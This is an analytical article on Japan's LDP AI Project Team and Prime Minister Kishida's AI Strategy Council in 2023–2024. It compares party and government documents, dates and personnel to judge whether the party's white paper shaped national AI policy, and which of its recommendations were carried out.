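# The LDP AI Project Team and the Kishida government's AI Strategy Council

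## The party team, the government council and how they worked together

Two small bodies were central to Japan's policy on generative AI in 2023 and 2024. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed the country for most of the time since 1955, founded its Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI Project Team) on 3 February 2023. Three months later Prime Minister Fumio Kishida set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight outside experts, which first met on 11 May. By the time Kishida left office on 1 October 2024, Japan had guidelines for AI businesses and an AI Safety Institute. As president of the G7, it had also led the Hiroshima AI Process, the talks on a code of conduct for AI developers. Work had begun on the AI law that parliament passed in May 2025.

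The party and the government explain the origin of these policies differently. In the LDP's *Urgent Proposal on Ensuring AI Safety and Promoting AI Use* (2023), the party's digital headquarters wrote that its AI white paper of April 2023 had helped prompt the government to speed up its work on AI, and it counted Kishida's G7 initiative and the AI Strategy Council among the results. Government papers attribute the same measures to the prime minister's instructions, older strategies, ministry plans and the G7. The dates alone don't show whether the party led or wrote down what ministries were already preparing, because the same policies appear in party and government papers within weeks of each other, and the people behind those papers met regularly.

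### How an LDP proposal becomes party policy

Project teams are the lowest level of the LDP's policymaking structure. The AI Project Team belonged to the party's Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, then led by Takuya Hirai, a member of the lower house. The headquarters belonged to the Policy Research Council, the body that decides which policies and bills the party puts forward. Both names appear on the cover of the LDP's general programme for digital policy, *Digital Nippon 2023* (2023).

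The team's 2023 White Paper moved through the party's approval process quickly. A draft of the LDP's *AI White Paper* (2023) from 30 March is stamped "strictly confidential", though a law firm's notice of the same date, Sanbe's *AI White Paper* (2023), pointed readers to the full text online. The LDP's *AI White Paper (Summary)* (2023), in a file from 13 April, no longer has the word "draft" on its cover. Masaaki Taira, the team's chair, announced on Twitter that the Policy Research Council had approved the paper and that it was now LDP policy; nishio's *AI web3 White Paper* (2023) preserves a machine translation of the post.

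That approval commits the party but not the cabinet. The LDP's power over the cabinet is uneven, but it has something close to a veto over bills. Under an informal agreement from the late 1960s, the Policy Research Council screens every government bill before it reaches the Diet, Japan's parliament, The Japan Times reported in *LDP policy panel calls the shots, not Diet* (2004). The party's General Council must then also approve the bill, after which LDP members have to vote for it. The LDP has kept this practice through its coalition governments, and according to the Tokyo Foundation, a think tank, the party can drastically rewrite or reject a bill at this stage.

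No such agreement obliges the cabinet to take up the party's proposals. When the party asks for a new strategy, office or subsidy, its paper is a request to ministers. This was still the practice in May 2026, when the digital minister met the party headquarters, "received" its latest proposal and exchanged views on it, according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026" from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026). The Tokyo Foundation adds that the Policy Research Council sometimes issues proposals that differ from government policy, so party approval does not show that the cabinet agrees.

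The veto also gave the party less control over AI than over taxes, for example, because until 2025 the government dealt with AI mainly through soft law, meaning voluntary guidelines that don't require a bill.

Political insiders cited by The Japan Times said the Policy Research Council makes the decisions the bureaucracy wants. They were describing the system in general, two decades before ChatGPT, so their remark proves nothing about AI policy. But it is a reason not to assume that an idea in a party paper began with the party.

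### The AI Project Team

Taira, a member of the lower house, also chaired the party's team on web3, a label for internet services built on blockchains. Akihisa Shiozaki, another lower-house member, served as the AI team's executive director. The team held seven hearings in February and March 2023 and wrote its white paper out of them. Some of what it heard was dramatic. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, told the politicians that the new language models would probably affect almost all existing white-collar work. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony compared what was happening to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. (Both men took seats on the government's council in May.)

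The team based its recommendations on this and grouped them under five headings: a new national AI strategy, a domestic base for developing AI, thorough use of AI in government, support for its use in business, and a new approach to regulation.

The team's politicians shared the drafting with a working group that included practising lawyers. One of them was Hiroyuki Sanbe, whose firm said that the 2023 White Paper included recommendations from his group. In February 2024, volunteers from the working group brought the team an outline of an AI law, which four attorneys and a law professor presented. With their help, a party team with no civil servants of its own could produce something that looked like a ministry's legislative outline, though it had no means of turning it into a government bill.

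### The AI Strategy Council

Kishida's council sat beneath a committee of ministers called the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. The Chief Cabinet Secretary, who coordinates the government's business, chairs the committee, and all cabinet ministers belong to it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Overviews of Interim Report*. A prime minister's decision of April 2021, the Cabinet Office's *On the Establishment of the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council* (2021), assigned the committee to coordinate the separate headquarters for science, digital policy, intellectual property, space and other fields, and to carry forward the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the government's yearly plan for science and technology.

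Matsuo chaired the eight experts. The others were:

- Arisa Ema, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives
- Yoshihiro Kawahara, a professor of engineering at the same university
- Shinichi Yamaguchi, an associate professor at the International University of Japan who studies false information online
- Atsushi Okada, an attorney at the firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto
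- Hiroaki Kitano, chief executive of Sony Research
- Kunihiro Tanaka, president of the cloud company Sakura Internet
- Yohei Sadoshima, president of Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists

Kishida attended the opening meeting with the ministers for science, communications and cybersecurity, while the digital, education and industry ministries sent deputies. The meeting lasted forty minutes, and the ministers submitted their remarks in writing to save time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the First AI Strategy Council Meeting* (2023). The experts' views differed. One called it unproductive to argue over whether to have binding AI law or none, since well-made rules can help businesses plan. The summary also records calls for soft law as far as possible and for a Japanese language model at least the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The argument for the model was that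 a country without its own would be writing safety rules for a black box. The summary does not name the speakers, so outsiders can only guess who held which view.

Kishida closed by saying he wanted the council's results to feed into the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the government's annual economic and fiscal guidelines, and international rule-making. The council could therefore adopt its own papers, and that same month it adopted a provisional summary of the issues. It could not spend money, instruct a ministry or send a bill to parliament. Even its most formal product, an interim report on AI legislation, was submitted to the ministers' committee. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the 21st Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council* (2025) records that the committee took note of the report in February 2025, after Kishida had left office, by circulating the papers without meeting.

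It is hard to tell how much the experts changed the texts they reviewed. On 22 May 2024 they spent another forty-minute meeting on several papers, including the AI chapter of that year's Integrated Innovation Strategy. The Cabinet Office listed the draft chapter in its *Summary of the Ninth AI Strategy Council Meeting* (2024) but withheld the text, so outsiders cannot compare it with the version the cabinet adopted. The experts were commenting on an existing draft, which is a weaker position than writing it.

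### The officials behind the council

The AI Strategy Team, a group of ministry officials under Kishida's special adviser Hideki Murai, did the writing. Kishida described it as a team under the council, although it had first met on 24 April 2023, before the council existed. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the First AI Strategy Team Meeting* (2023) has three main items for the 25-minute meeting: precautions for civil servants who use ChatGPT, examples of its use in the ministries, and preparations for the G7 meeting of digital ministers. The officials confirmed how existing security rules applied to chatbots and passed the matter to another interministerial committee for formal agreement.

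The communications ministry's *AI Strategy Team Member List* names fourteen officials besides Murai. They came from the Cabinet Office's science secretariat, the Digital Agency, the cybersecurity centre, the communications, foreign, education and industry ministries, the intellectual property secretariat and the Personal Information Protection Commission. Most were division directors or the equivalent, the rank at which officials do the drafting in Japanese ministries. The list included nobody from the finance ministry, the labour ministry or the Consumer Affairs Agency.

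The individual ministries kept control of the money. In written remarks for the council's first meeting, the industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, was already committing funds from the previous year's supplementary budget to enlarge ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI, and to help companies obtain computing power. The communications minister offered language data from a research institute under his ministry, and the education minister was consulting experts on guidance for schools. None of them had waited for the council's advice, so these three plans, at least, give some support to the government's account of where its policy came from.

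The division of labour was fairly clear. The party team heard from companies and experts and made public demands, while the council gave its opinions to the prime minister. Murai's officials wrote the proposals that survived into government documents, and the ministries paid for them from their own budgets.

### Briefings from the ministries to the party

The two bodies worked closely together. The AI Project Team held 33 numbered sessions from 10 April 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman spoke, to 21 March 2024. Central government bodies presented at 14 of them. The communications ministry appeared at eight, the Cabinet Office at seven and the industry ministry at six.

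The timing of these visits matters more than their number, because officials sometimes briefed the party team while the work they described was still under way. On 11 May 2023, the day the council first met, the Cabinet Office briefed the team about it. Two weeks later, officials from four ministries and agencies reported on the G7 summit in Hiroshima. On 22 November, the Cabinet Office explained the AI measures in the supplementary budget. On 26 January 2024, it presented the AI Safety Institute, which opened the next month, and the communications and industry ministries explained the guidelines for AI businesses that they were still preparing.

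The party team thus knew a good deal about the government's plans before it wrote its second white paper, published on 11 April 2024. If the government later did something the paper recommended, it may have been responding to the recommendation, or the politicians may have endorsed a plan that officials had shown them a few weeks earlier. LDP politicians surely also questioned the officials and told them what they wanted, but this is much harder to trace because the party does not publish what anyone says in such meetings.

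For the 2023 White Paper the problem is smaller, since most of these briefings came after it.

### Whose views each body heard

Businesses dominated the party team's list of speakers. OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services each presented twice in those 33 sessions, and Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Salesforce and Adobe once each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended in person. Among Japanese companies, the team heard from SoftBank, NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, two large banks and two insurers. It also invited municipalities that were trying out chatbots and a fair number of academics, including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who warns of the dangers of advanced systems. No trade unions, consumer organisations or associations of writers or artists appeared. Copyright came up in a session where the Agency for Cultural Affairs presented, so the team could have heard authors' worries indirectly.

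The council was less commercial, with academics in half of its seats. Sadoshima worked with creative people, though an agent's interests are not always the same as the artists'. Organised labour and consumers had no seat here either. Other government panels did include consumer representatives. The communications ministry's *Members of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2025) lists a representative of Shufuren, a long-established federation of housewives' groups. The Cabinet Office itself put a consumer advisers' association and Keidanren, the big-business federation, on the study group it formed in 2024 to consider AI legislation.

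The LDP's own young advisers criticised its secrecy. In 2023 the party appointed ten people in their twenties as "reverse mentors" to older politicians. They liked the access to experts and the freedom junior members had to speak. But in the LDP's *Proposal on the Organisation and Running of the Digital Society Promotion Headquarters*, they complained that the headquarters published hardly any of its materials, that good discussion stayed within the ruling party, and that nobody could follow what became of the issues raised. The party keeps speakers' names and words private so that people will debate more freely. The mentors accepted this aim but proposed degrees of openness instead of a blanket rule. They were criticising the digital division's meetings in general. The AI Project Team was more open in one respect, because it published its white papers and, with the 2024 one, the names of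 the organisations it had heard from.

More recently, a business group has also complained about how the government consults. In June 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy objected in its *Opinion on the AI Basic Plan (Draft)* (2026) that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on its national AI plan. The association asked for about a month, though it acknowledged that the law did not require a consultation.

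By then, new bodies had taken over both roles. The AI Act of 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters of all ministers under the prime minister. Its expert panel elected Matsuo as chair on 19 September 2025, with all eight of the AI Strategy Council's original members present, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the First AI Strategy Expert Panel Meeting* (2025). On the party side, an AI and web3 subcommittee of the same LDP digital headquarters now writes the proposals, most recently the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026).

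## Whether the party's white paper led the government

### The party's account

The Liberal Democratic Party made its boldest claim a year after the events, in its *AI White Paper 2024* (2024). In it, the AI Project Team called its first white paper "the beginning of everything" and the Big Bang of AI in Japan. The team wrote that the government had already acted on most of the first paper's recommendations, citing first the creation of the AI Strategy Council and the AI Strategy Team. It credited the year's progress to both its own foresight and the government's quick reaction.

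There is a good case that the white paper led the government. The government had adopted an AI strategy in 2019 and updated it several times, most recently as AI Strategy 2022. In its draft of 30 March 2023, the LDP project team noted that officials had no plans for an "AI Strategy 2023". It understood that the government would only report its progress on AI in one chapter of the Integrated Innovation Strategy. The team thought this was too little when the United States had announced $2.6 billion for AI computing and data. It asked for a new national strategy and a *shireitō* (literally "control tower"), the usual Japanese term for an office that directs policy across ministries. It wanted this office to have a bigger organisation behind it and to draw on outside experts and companies. The AI Strategy Team and the council both met for the first time in the six weeks after the draft.

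The party has been careless with its own history, though. The 2024 White Paper says the team recognised the impact of generative AI when people first began talking about ChatGPT, in late autumn 2022, but the party founded the team only in February 2023. In a 2026 paper, the party wrote that it had pursued "the world's most AI-friendly society" since the first white paper. That slogan is in neither the March 2023 draft of the first white paper nor the party's summary of the finished version, and it first appears in the 2024 White Paper. These errors are minor, but they make the party seem to have acted earlier or more consistently than it did, so dated documents are a better guide than its later accounts.

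Japan had been writing AI strategies since the mid-2010s, according to *Japan's AI Governance Strategy* (Ichikawa, 2025), an analysis for an American think tank. "The beginning of everything" is therefore also wrong if it means AI policy in general, and is plausible only for generative AI.

### The government's account

On 26 May 2023, two weeks after its first meeting, the AI Strategy Council issued its provisional summary of the issues. The eight experts wrote that they had prepared it on the prime minister's instructions, after intensive discussions with the AI Strategy Team. They presented it as a supplement to AI Strategy 2022 and to the government's principles for human-centred AI, and they referred several times to the G7 summit in Hiroshima. An appendix on the debate abroad covered seven countries or blocs and the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful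 models. The experts did not mention the LDP, and the only white paper they mentioned was a British one.

This silence is weak evidence, since a panel of outside experts advising the whole government had reasons not to credit a political party, even if it had drawn on the party's work. The ministers' silence is a little more interesting because they were LDP politicians. In their written remarks for the first meeting, they described their own ministries' plans and the G7 but did not mention their party's white paper.

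The party and the government also wanted different things, so the government followed the white paper loosely, if at all. The party had asked for a new basic strategy, but the experts wrote that the government was keeping its existing one and only needed to sort out the risks and questions that generative AI had added. Kishida told the council that its results would go into the Integrated Innovation Strategy, which the politicians had thought inadequate.

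The party and the experts came closest on the *shireitō*. The experts noted a view, without saying whose, that the government needed a stronger one, and responded that the council and the AI Strategy Team should be at the centre of policymaking. But a year later the party gave the title to the AI Strategy Team and a second team of officials for international strategy, leaving out the council. It also asked for more staff to support the two teams. By the party's later reading, the recommendation therefore fits the officials' team better than the council of experts.

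### The dates

The party's records, the Cabinet Office's summaries and press reports give this order of events for 2023:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February | The LDP founds the AI Project Team; the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency brief its first meeting |
| 17 February | Yutaka Matsuo speaks to the team |
| 14 March | Hiroaki Kitano speaks to the team |
| 30 March | The team has a full draft of its white paper |
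| 10 April | Sam Altman of OpenAI speaks to the team |
| About 13 April | The party's Policy Research Council approves the white paper |
| 24 April | The AI Strategy Team meets for the first time |
| 29–30 April | G7 digital ministers meet in Takasaki |
| 9 May | Taira's teams hand their white papers to Kishida; Kishida announces the AI Strategy Council |
| 11 May | The council meets for the first time; the Cabinet Office briefs the party team about it |
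| 26 May | The council issues its provisional summary |

The approval date is an inference. The surviving copy of Taira's post announcing the approval is undated, and the best evidence is the file name of the party's summary, which translates roughly as "draft mark removed, 2023.4.13 final". That file could date from a few days before or after the decision. Altman visited eleven days after the draft, so he cannot have inspired the paper, though he may have affected the final text or the attention it received.

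The AI Strategy Team came about eleven days after the approval, which gave the government time to react to the party's paper, particularly as a law firm had already pointed readers to it in March. But the press gave other reasons for the team. The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, citing the Yomiuri newspaper, reported on 22 April that ministries were starting to use ChatGPT and were worried about wrong answers and leaks of confidential information. Japan was also about to host the G7 digital ministers and wanted a commitment to "responsible AI" in their joint statement. The agenda of the team's first meeting closely matches these reasons.

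The LDP reported that Taira's AI and web3 teams delivered their white papers to Kishida at his office on 9 May; nishio (2023), in *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy*, preserves a machine translation of the report. The same day, at a separate meeting in the same building, Kishida told six AI entrepreneurs and specialists in their thirties and forties that he would set up a strategy council, according to Jiji Press (2023), in *Japan Govt to Set Up Strategic Conference on AI*. The order of the two meetings is unknown, because the LDP's report gives no time of day and Jiji's article, published at 20:54, shows only that Kishida had spoken by then.

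Two days after the announcement, the council met with its eight members in place, written statements from six ministers, and a list of issues that Kishida's adviser Hideki Murai presented before the experts spoke. Officials are very unlikely to have arranged all of this in 48 hours because of a paper Kishida received on a Tuesday. By then the white paper had been party policy for about four weeks, and handing it over was mostly a ceremony. If the party did prompt the government to create the council, it did so in April, in conversations that neither side has made public.

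The Cabinet Office's briefing on 11 May could suggest that the party had not designed the council, since the council's designers would not have needed a briefing. But the politicians may just have wanted to hear how the first meeting went.

The party and the government were also working towards the same deadlines. Kishida told officials to hurry so that AI policy would be in the economic and fiscal guidelines due in June, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Panel Starts Discussions on AI Policy* (2023). The G7 summit in Hiroshima was in mid-May, and the party's white paper urged the government to use it to help write international rules. The spread of ChatGPT through the ministries, the G7 presidency and the June guidelines gave Kishida enough reasons to set up a council that spring, even if no politician had written about AI.

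The white paper may still have brought the decision forward, or made it easier for Kishida by assuring him of his party's support. In its urgent proposal later in 2023, the party claimed only that the paper had helped prompt the government to speed up, which fits the dates much better than the Big Bang account does.

### What the politicians have said since

According to PR Times (2026), a press-release service, Taira told a summit in 2026 that when he creates a project team, "it almost becomes national policy". He gave his teams on web3 and generative AI as examples. But he was announcing the work of another project team at the time, and he was boasting about his record in general, not speaking specifically about April 2023.

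His executive director, Akihisa Shiozaki, discussed both the party's proposal and the Hiroshima AI Process in a talk at a Tokyo conference in summer 2023, according to nishio's *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, which summarizes a CNET Japan article. The summary includes nothing on whether the proposal led to the Hiroshima process.

Murai would be the best witness, because he ran the AI Strategy Team and presented the issues to the council. The Cabinet Office's summaries of those first meetings record that he opened the discussion and introduced the topics, but not what he said. The account of who prompted whom therefore comes almost entirely from the party, which benefits from it.

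### People who served both sides

The party and the government may also have reached similar positions because they consulted the same people. Matsuo and Kitano both spoke to the AI Project Team before they joined the council. Atsushi Okada had a larger role. The March draft lists him in the five-person working group that helped write it, and six weeks later he was on the council. He kept both roles and was one of the volunteers who presented the outline of an AI law to the party in February 2024.

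The contacts continued after the council started work. Shinichi Yamaguchi, another of its members, spoke to the party about disinformation in June 2023. Matsuo returned in November and again the following March, when Kunihiro Tanaka's company, Sakura Internet, also presented. So five of the eight experts had some connection with the party's team, Tanaka through his company, but only three had one before May 2023. The party's lists for February and March include no one who would connect Arisa Ema, Yoshihiro Kawahara or Yohei Sadoshima to the team.

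Some of the party's helpers later moved into government work. Keiji Tonomura, who also belonged to the 2023 working group, and Naoto Ikegai, a 2024 volunteer, joined the government's study group on AI legislation. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the 13th AI Strategy Council Meeting* (2025), which covers a joint session with that group, lists both as members. But it also lists Fumiko Kudo, who was one of the six people Kishida met on 9 May 2023 and is not in the party team's lists. Japan had few specialists in AI policy, so anyone setting up a committee was likely to choose from the same people, and the government probably didn't need the LDP to find Matsuo, a professor at the country's best-known university.

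In May 2025, Taira, by then digital minister, received the latest proposal from the party headquarters his team had belonged to, according to the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025).

This overlap helps explain why the two sides had similar ideas, but not why the government acted in April and May. It also doesn't refute the party's claim of influence. Okada could have brought the white paper's ideas to the council, in which case the party did influence the government, though through him rather than the document. Or he, Matsuo and Kitano could have given both bodies opinions they already held, in which case the party and the government were receiving the same advice.

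### The shared wording

In one case, the shared wording almost certainly came from one person, Kitano. His comparison of AI with the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet appears prominently in the white paper. At the council's first meeting, which the Cabinet Office lists him as attending, an unnamed expert listed the same three inventions in the same order. Two weeks later the experts began their provisional summary with the engine and the internet. The simplest explanation is that Kitano repeated himself and his colleagues liked the comparison.

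The match on risk is more important, because it concerns what the government might regulate. The white paper called for work on three areas that might need legislation, namely serious violations of human rights, national security, and improper interference in democratic processes. On 11 May the expert who found it unproductive to argue over whether to have binding law told the council that reasonable regulation should take account of serious human-rights risks, security risks and the risk of interference in democracy. The three risks appear in the same order and in nearly identical Japanese terms.

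Okada is an obvious candidate because he had helped with the white paper and was the only practising attorney among the eight, and because the remarks that follow in the summary are about how Japanese statutes are drafted. But any other member could have read the white paper by then. The three areas were also not the party's invention, since its politicians had presented them as a rough grouping of the risks that other countries were already discussing how to regulate.

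In their provisional summary, the experts warned against treating hard law and soft law as the only two choices, and they wanted rules that make business more predictable. The same unnamed expert had made both points on 11 May. However, the experts did not keep the three areas as a framework. They instead listed seven risks: leaks of confidential and personal data, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, the use of AI in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. This looks more like a list of problems for particular ministries than a plan for a law, which is unsurprising because ministry officials were involved. On 22 May, four days before publication, they met to discuss how to finish the experts' paper, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Fourth AI Strategy Team Meeting* (2023).

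A third phrase, "plausible lies", was in government use years before the party's team existed. The politicians warned that language models mix plausible lies into their answers, and the council's experts used the same words. Comparing the texts alone would suggest that the government's paper borrowed from the party's, but the experts attributed the concern to the government's earlier council on human-centred AI, whose principles date from 2019. That council had worried about people spreading plausible lies and destabilising society, which is a slightly different problem from a chatbot's mistakes.

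The best example of wording passing from the party to the government came later. In April 2024 the AI Project Team proposed making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country, meaning the country that best understands AI and where AI is easiest to research, develop and deploy. Ten months later, in the interim report on AI legislation, the Cabinet Office gave the aim as "the friendliest country in the world for developing and implementing AI". In the English version of its July 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office (2026) used the phrase "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

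The party's slogan and the plan's wording are less alike in Japanese than in English. The party used the loanword *furendorī*, while the Cabinet Secretariat's Japanese text of the plan refers to the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI. Still, that is nearly how the party defined its slogan. The government probably took the idea from the party, though adopting a slogan commits a government to very little.

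### What the party took from the government

Information also went from the government to the party from the beginning. The Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency briefed the AI Project Team on the day the party founded it. When the politicians wrote eight weeks later that officials had no plans for an AI Strategy 2023, they used a Japanese phrase that marks something the writer has been told. So their central complaint about the government probably rested on information from officials. An official who wanted a new strategy may have mentioned the lack of one to politicians who could complain about it in public, but it is just as possible that the politicians asked a routine question and didn't like the answer.

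The white paper also built on existing programmes. For computing power, it pointed to the ABCI supercomputer as a model to expand, and for training, it called on the government to continue the measures in AI Strategy 2022. These recommendations read more like requests to extend what ministries were already doing than like a new beginning.

By 2024 the party was openly borrowing material for its white paper. It based its diagram of the data available for training AI on work from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, the public research institute that runs ABCI. Junichi Tsujii, a senior researcher there, had spoken to the team on 1 March, six weeks before the paper came out.

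This makes it hard to draw conclusions from similar passages in the two sides' papers of that year. The 2024 White Paper, for example, described American companies pushing ahead with large general-purpose models while Japan and other countries looked for a way forward with small, efficient models or combinations of several. The party published it on 11 April, almost six weeks before the Cabinet Office showed the council its unpublished draft for the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024. But officials had briefed the party throughout the winter, so even a close match with the government's strategy would not show who wrote the passage first.

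## Which recommendations the government carried out

In its 2024 White Paper, the AI Project Team claimed that the government had acted on most of the recommendations in the team's first White Paper. The team wrote in the text that most had become reality, but in the one-page summary chart it wrote that most were realised or under way. The Cabinet Office had given the party a status report on 10 April 2024, the day before the date on the paper, so the politicians probably had the officials' account of progress.

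The table lists the main recommendations of the 2023 White Paper, except those on legislation, to test the claim. "Carried out" means that the government did what the party asked, whether or not the request was the reason.

| Recommendation | What the government did | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new national AI strategy | Kept its existing strategy; adopted a separate plan only under the AI Act of 2025 | May 2023; December 2025 | Not carried out under Kishida |
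| An office to lead AI policy | Created the AI Strategy Team and the AI Strategy Council, without full-time staff for the team | April–May 2023 | Carried out in part |
| More computing power | Committed money to expand the ABCI supercomputer; helped companies obtain computing power | From May 2023 | Carried out |
| Data for training AI | Prepared to offer developers Japanese text from a public institute | Late 2023 to early 2024 | Carried out in part |
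| Use of AI in government | Agreed common rules for ministries and ran trials | 2023 | Carried out in part |
| Guidelines for schools | Issued provisional guidelines | By December 2023 | Carried out |
| Guidance on copyright | Published an interpretation of existing law | By April 2024 | Carried out |
| Guidelines for business | Published the AI Guidelines for Business | April 2024 | Carried out |
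| A leading part in G7 rule-making | Led the Hiroshima AI Process | May–December 2023 | Carried out |
| AI smart cities | – | – | No evidence found |
| Chief digital officers | – | – | No evidence found |

The government carried out five of the eleven recommendations in full and another three in part, so "most" is accurate only if the partial ones are included, as they are in the chart. A simple count also overstates how much the government did, because it gives school guidelines the same weight as a national strategy. The strategy was the white paper's first request, and the subtitle of the March 2023 draft was "Japan's National Strategy in the New Era of AI".

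The LDP did not mention smart cities or chief digital officers when it listed the government's achievements in December 2023 and April 2024, though it had good reason to. Some ministry may still have acted on these recommendations. In 2024 the project team asked for a similar post, a chief AI officer, in a wide range of organisations.

### The strategy and the office to lead it

The government turned down the largest request within weeks. In their provisional summary of May 2023, the council's experts wrote that Japan undoubtedly needed a bold strategy, but they kept the existing one. The government then included generative AI in that year's Integrated Innovation Strategy. According to Digital Watch's *Japan's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023*, the draft supported domestic AI development and also covered copyright infringement and leaks of confidential information.

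The business federation Keidanren also wanted more. Its *AI Utilization Strategy II For an AI-Powered Japan* (2023), published in October, has a section on formulating a comprehensive strategy. The council had kept the old strategy on 26 May 2023, but on 26 December 2024 it adopted an interim report that called for a new national one, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Panel Seeks Law to Gain Cooperation from AI Developers* (2024).

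The government had no separate plan when the party made its claim in April 2024. One followed in December 2025, thirty-two months after the white paper and after two changes of prime minister. The party can fairly say that the government came to share its view.

The government acted much faster on the *shireitō*, or lead office, though it did less than the party wanted. In its urgent proposal of December 2023, the party pointed out that the members of the AI Strategy Team and its international counterpart all had other jobs in their ministries, and asked for full-time staff in the teams' secretariat. Four months later it again asked for a stronger secretariat. In its interim report of December 2024, the council also called for a stronger *shireitō*, and at the same meeting Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba announced plans for a headquarters made up of all cabinet ministers.

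### Computing power and data

The order of events undermines the party's account most for its recommendation on computing power. The Cabinet Office's summary of the council's first meeting shows that industry minister Yasutoshi Nishimura was already drawing on the previous fiscal year's supplementary budget to expand ABCI. That fiscal year ended on 31 March, one day after the date on the party's draft, so the money predates the white paper.

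The white paper can't have been the reason the money existed, because the ministry already had it, but it could have influenced the decision to spend it on machines for large language models. Nishimura did not write when his ministry had made that decision, or how much ABCI would get.

The party can more plausibly claim credit for the larger sums that came later. Parliament passed another supplementary budget on 29 November 2023, with about ¥300 billion for AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Seventh AI Strategy Council Meeting* (2023). The ¥300 billion was for AI as a whole, not only computing power. The education ministry received about ¥38.1 billion in that budget to strengthen AI development. The government drew up the budget well after the white paper, but also after its own experts had written that computing power and data were the most important things the state could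 provide, and that the supply of computing power was far below what Japanese developers needed.

Developers gained access to more computing power. The institute that runs ABCI started a programme that let builders of language models reserve 40 to 80 of its nodes for up to 60 days, according to the education and science ministry's white paper *How AI will transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024). In February 2024 the industry ministry began GENIAC, a programme for companies developing their own models. It helps developers obtain computing power, links them to organisations that hold useful data, and puts them in contact with each other, according to *Securing Japan's AI Competitiveness and AI Safety* (2025) by Tsuruoka, an official at the ministry.

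Progress on data was slower. In May 2023 the communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, suggested using data from the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. In December he said the institute would start offering its Japanese text to domestic AI developers around the new year. The Cabinet Office also showed the party an action plan for making more training data available. In April 2024 the party was still asking for a permanent scheme to supply and manage data held by public bodies, so it is unlikely to have considered this recommendation finished.

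### Ministries, schools and copyright

Ministries agreed on common rules for using generative AI in their work, according to a list of measures the Cabinet Office (2024) published in March. By December 2023 the Digital Agency had built a secure environment where ministries could test the technology. This fell short of the thorough use of AI that the party had asked for. In its second white paper, the party requested new guidelines on how officials should handle confidential information, a main worry from the start. Large-scale use came later. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to make the government's own AI service, Gennai, available to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026.

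The council's experts called pupils' use of chatbots for homework a pressing problem and noted that the education ministry aimed to have guidelines before the summer. The ministry was already consulting specialists by then. The party listed the finished guidelines among the government's achievements that December. The white paper may have prompted the ministry's consultation, but pupils' use of chatbots for homework was a sufficient reason to begin it.

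On copyright, the experts advised the government to explain the existing law first and then work out the difficult cases with specialists. A subcommittee of the government's Council for Cultural Affairs took on the difficult cases. By April 2024 it had published its views on using copyrighted works to train AI, on when AI output infringes copyright, and on whether that output can be copyrighted. These views clarified the existing law without changing it. The party praised the result and asked mainly for more publicity, so it had probably got what it wanted.

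### Business guidelines and the G7

Japan had voluntary AI guidelines before the party's team existed. The communications ministry had published one set in 2019, and the industry ministry had updated another in January 2022. In May 2023 the council's experts wrote that the spread of generative AI might require revisions. The two ministries then drafted a single set for companies that develop, provide or use AI, which their ministers presented to the council on 21 December. Kishida wanted the final version by March. Version 1.0 came out in April 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025, according to a timeline by the American think tank CSIS (2025).

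The government carried out this recommendation, although the guidelines are not binding. One of the council's experts warned that companies would struggle to tell what terms such as "transparency" and "appropriate use" required of them in practice. The expert saw the guidelines' flexibility as an advantage but wanted the government to build up case studies.

The Hiroshima AI Process is the most impressive item in the table and probably the hardest for the party to claim credit for. At the end of April 2023, the G7 digital ministers agreed to create a forum on generative AI, and the leaders launched it as the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May. On 1 December the digital ministers agreed on a policy framework with guiding principles and a code of conduct, and the leaders approved it that month. Each country decides whether to enforce the principles by law or leave them voluntary. A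 wider group of supporters has since grown to 56 countries and regions. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a system for developers to report on how they follow the code.

Japan held the G7 presidency regardless of what the party wrote, and the other members were discussing the same technology. The digital ministers reached their first agreement less than three weeks after the party approved its paper, and officials normally take longer than that to negotiate such texts.

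### How the AI Safety Institute came about

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) came from a later round of requests, and the dates are closer together. In early November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to study the safety of advanced AI. Kishida joined the leaders' session online, according to the Cabinet Office's *Response to the Proposals of the LDP's AI and Web3 Subcommittee*, so he could have known about the British plan without hearing of it from his party.

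At the same time, officials were briefing the party on AI policy abroad. On 8 November the Cabinet Office briefed the AI Project Team on a new American executive order on AI. On 29 November the Cabinet Office and the government's cybersecurity centre explained international guidelines for building secure AI systems to the team.

The party's digital headquarters issued its urgent proposal on 14 December. It cited the British summit, the two foreign institutes, the security guidelines and the executive order as evidence that other countries were moving beyond general rules. It asked the government to create a Japanese institute as soon as possible, involving several ministries and experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI. The institute was to draw up standards, do research, train specialists and work with its British and American counterparts.

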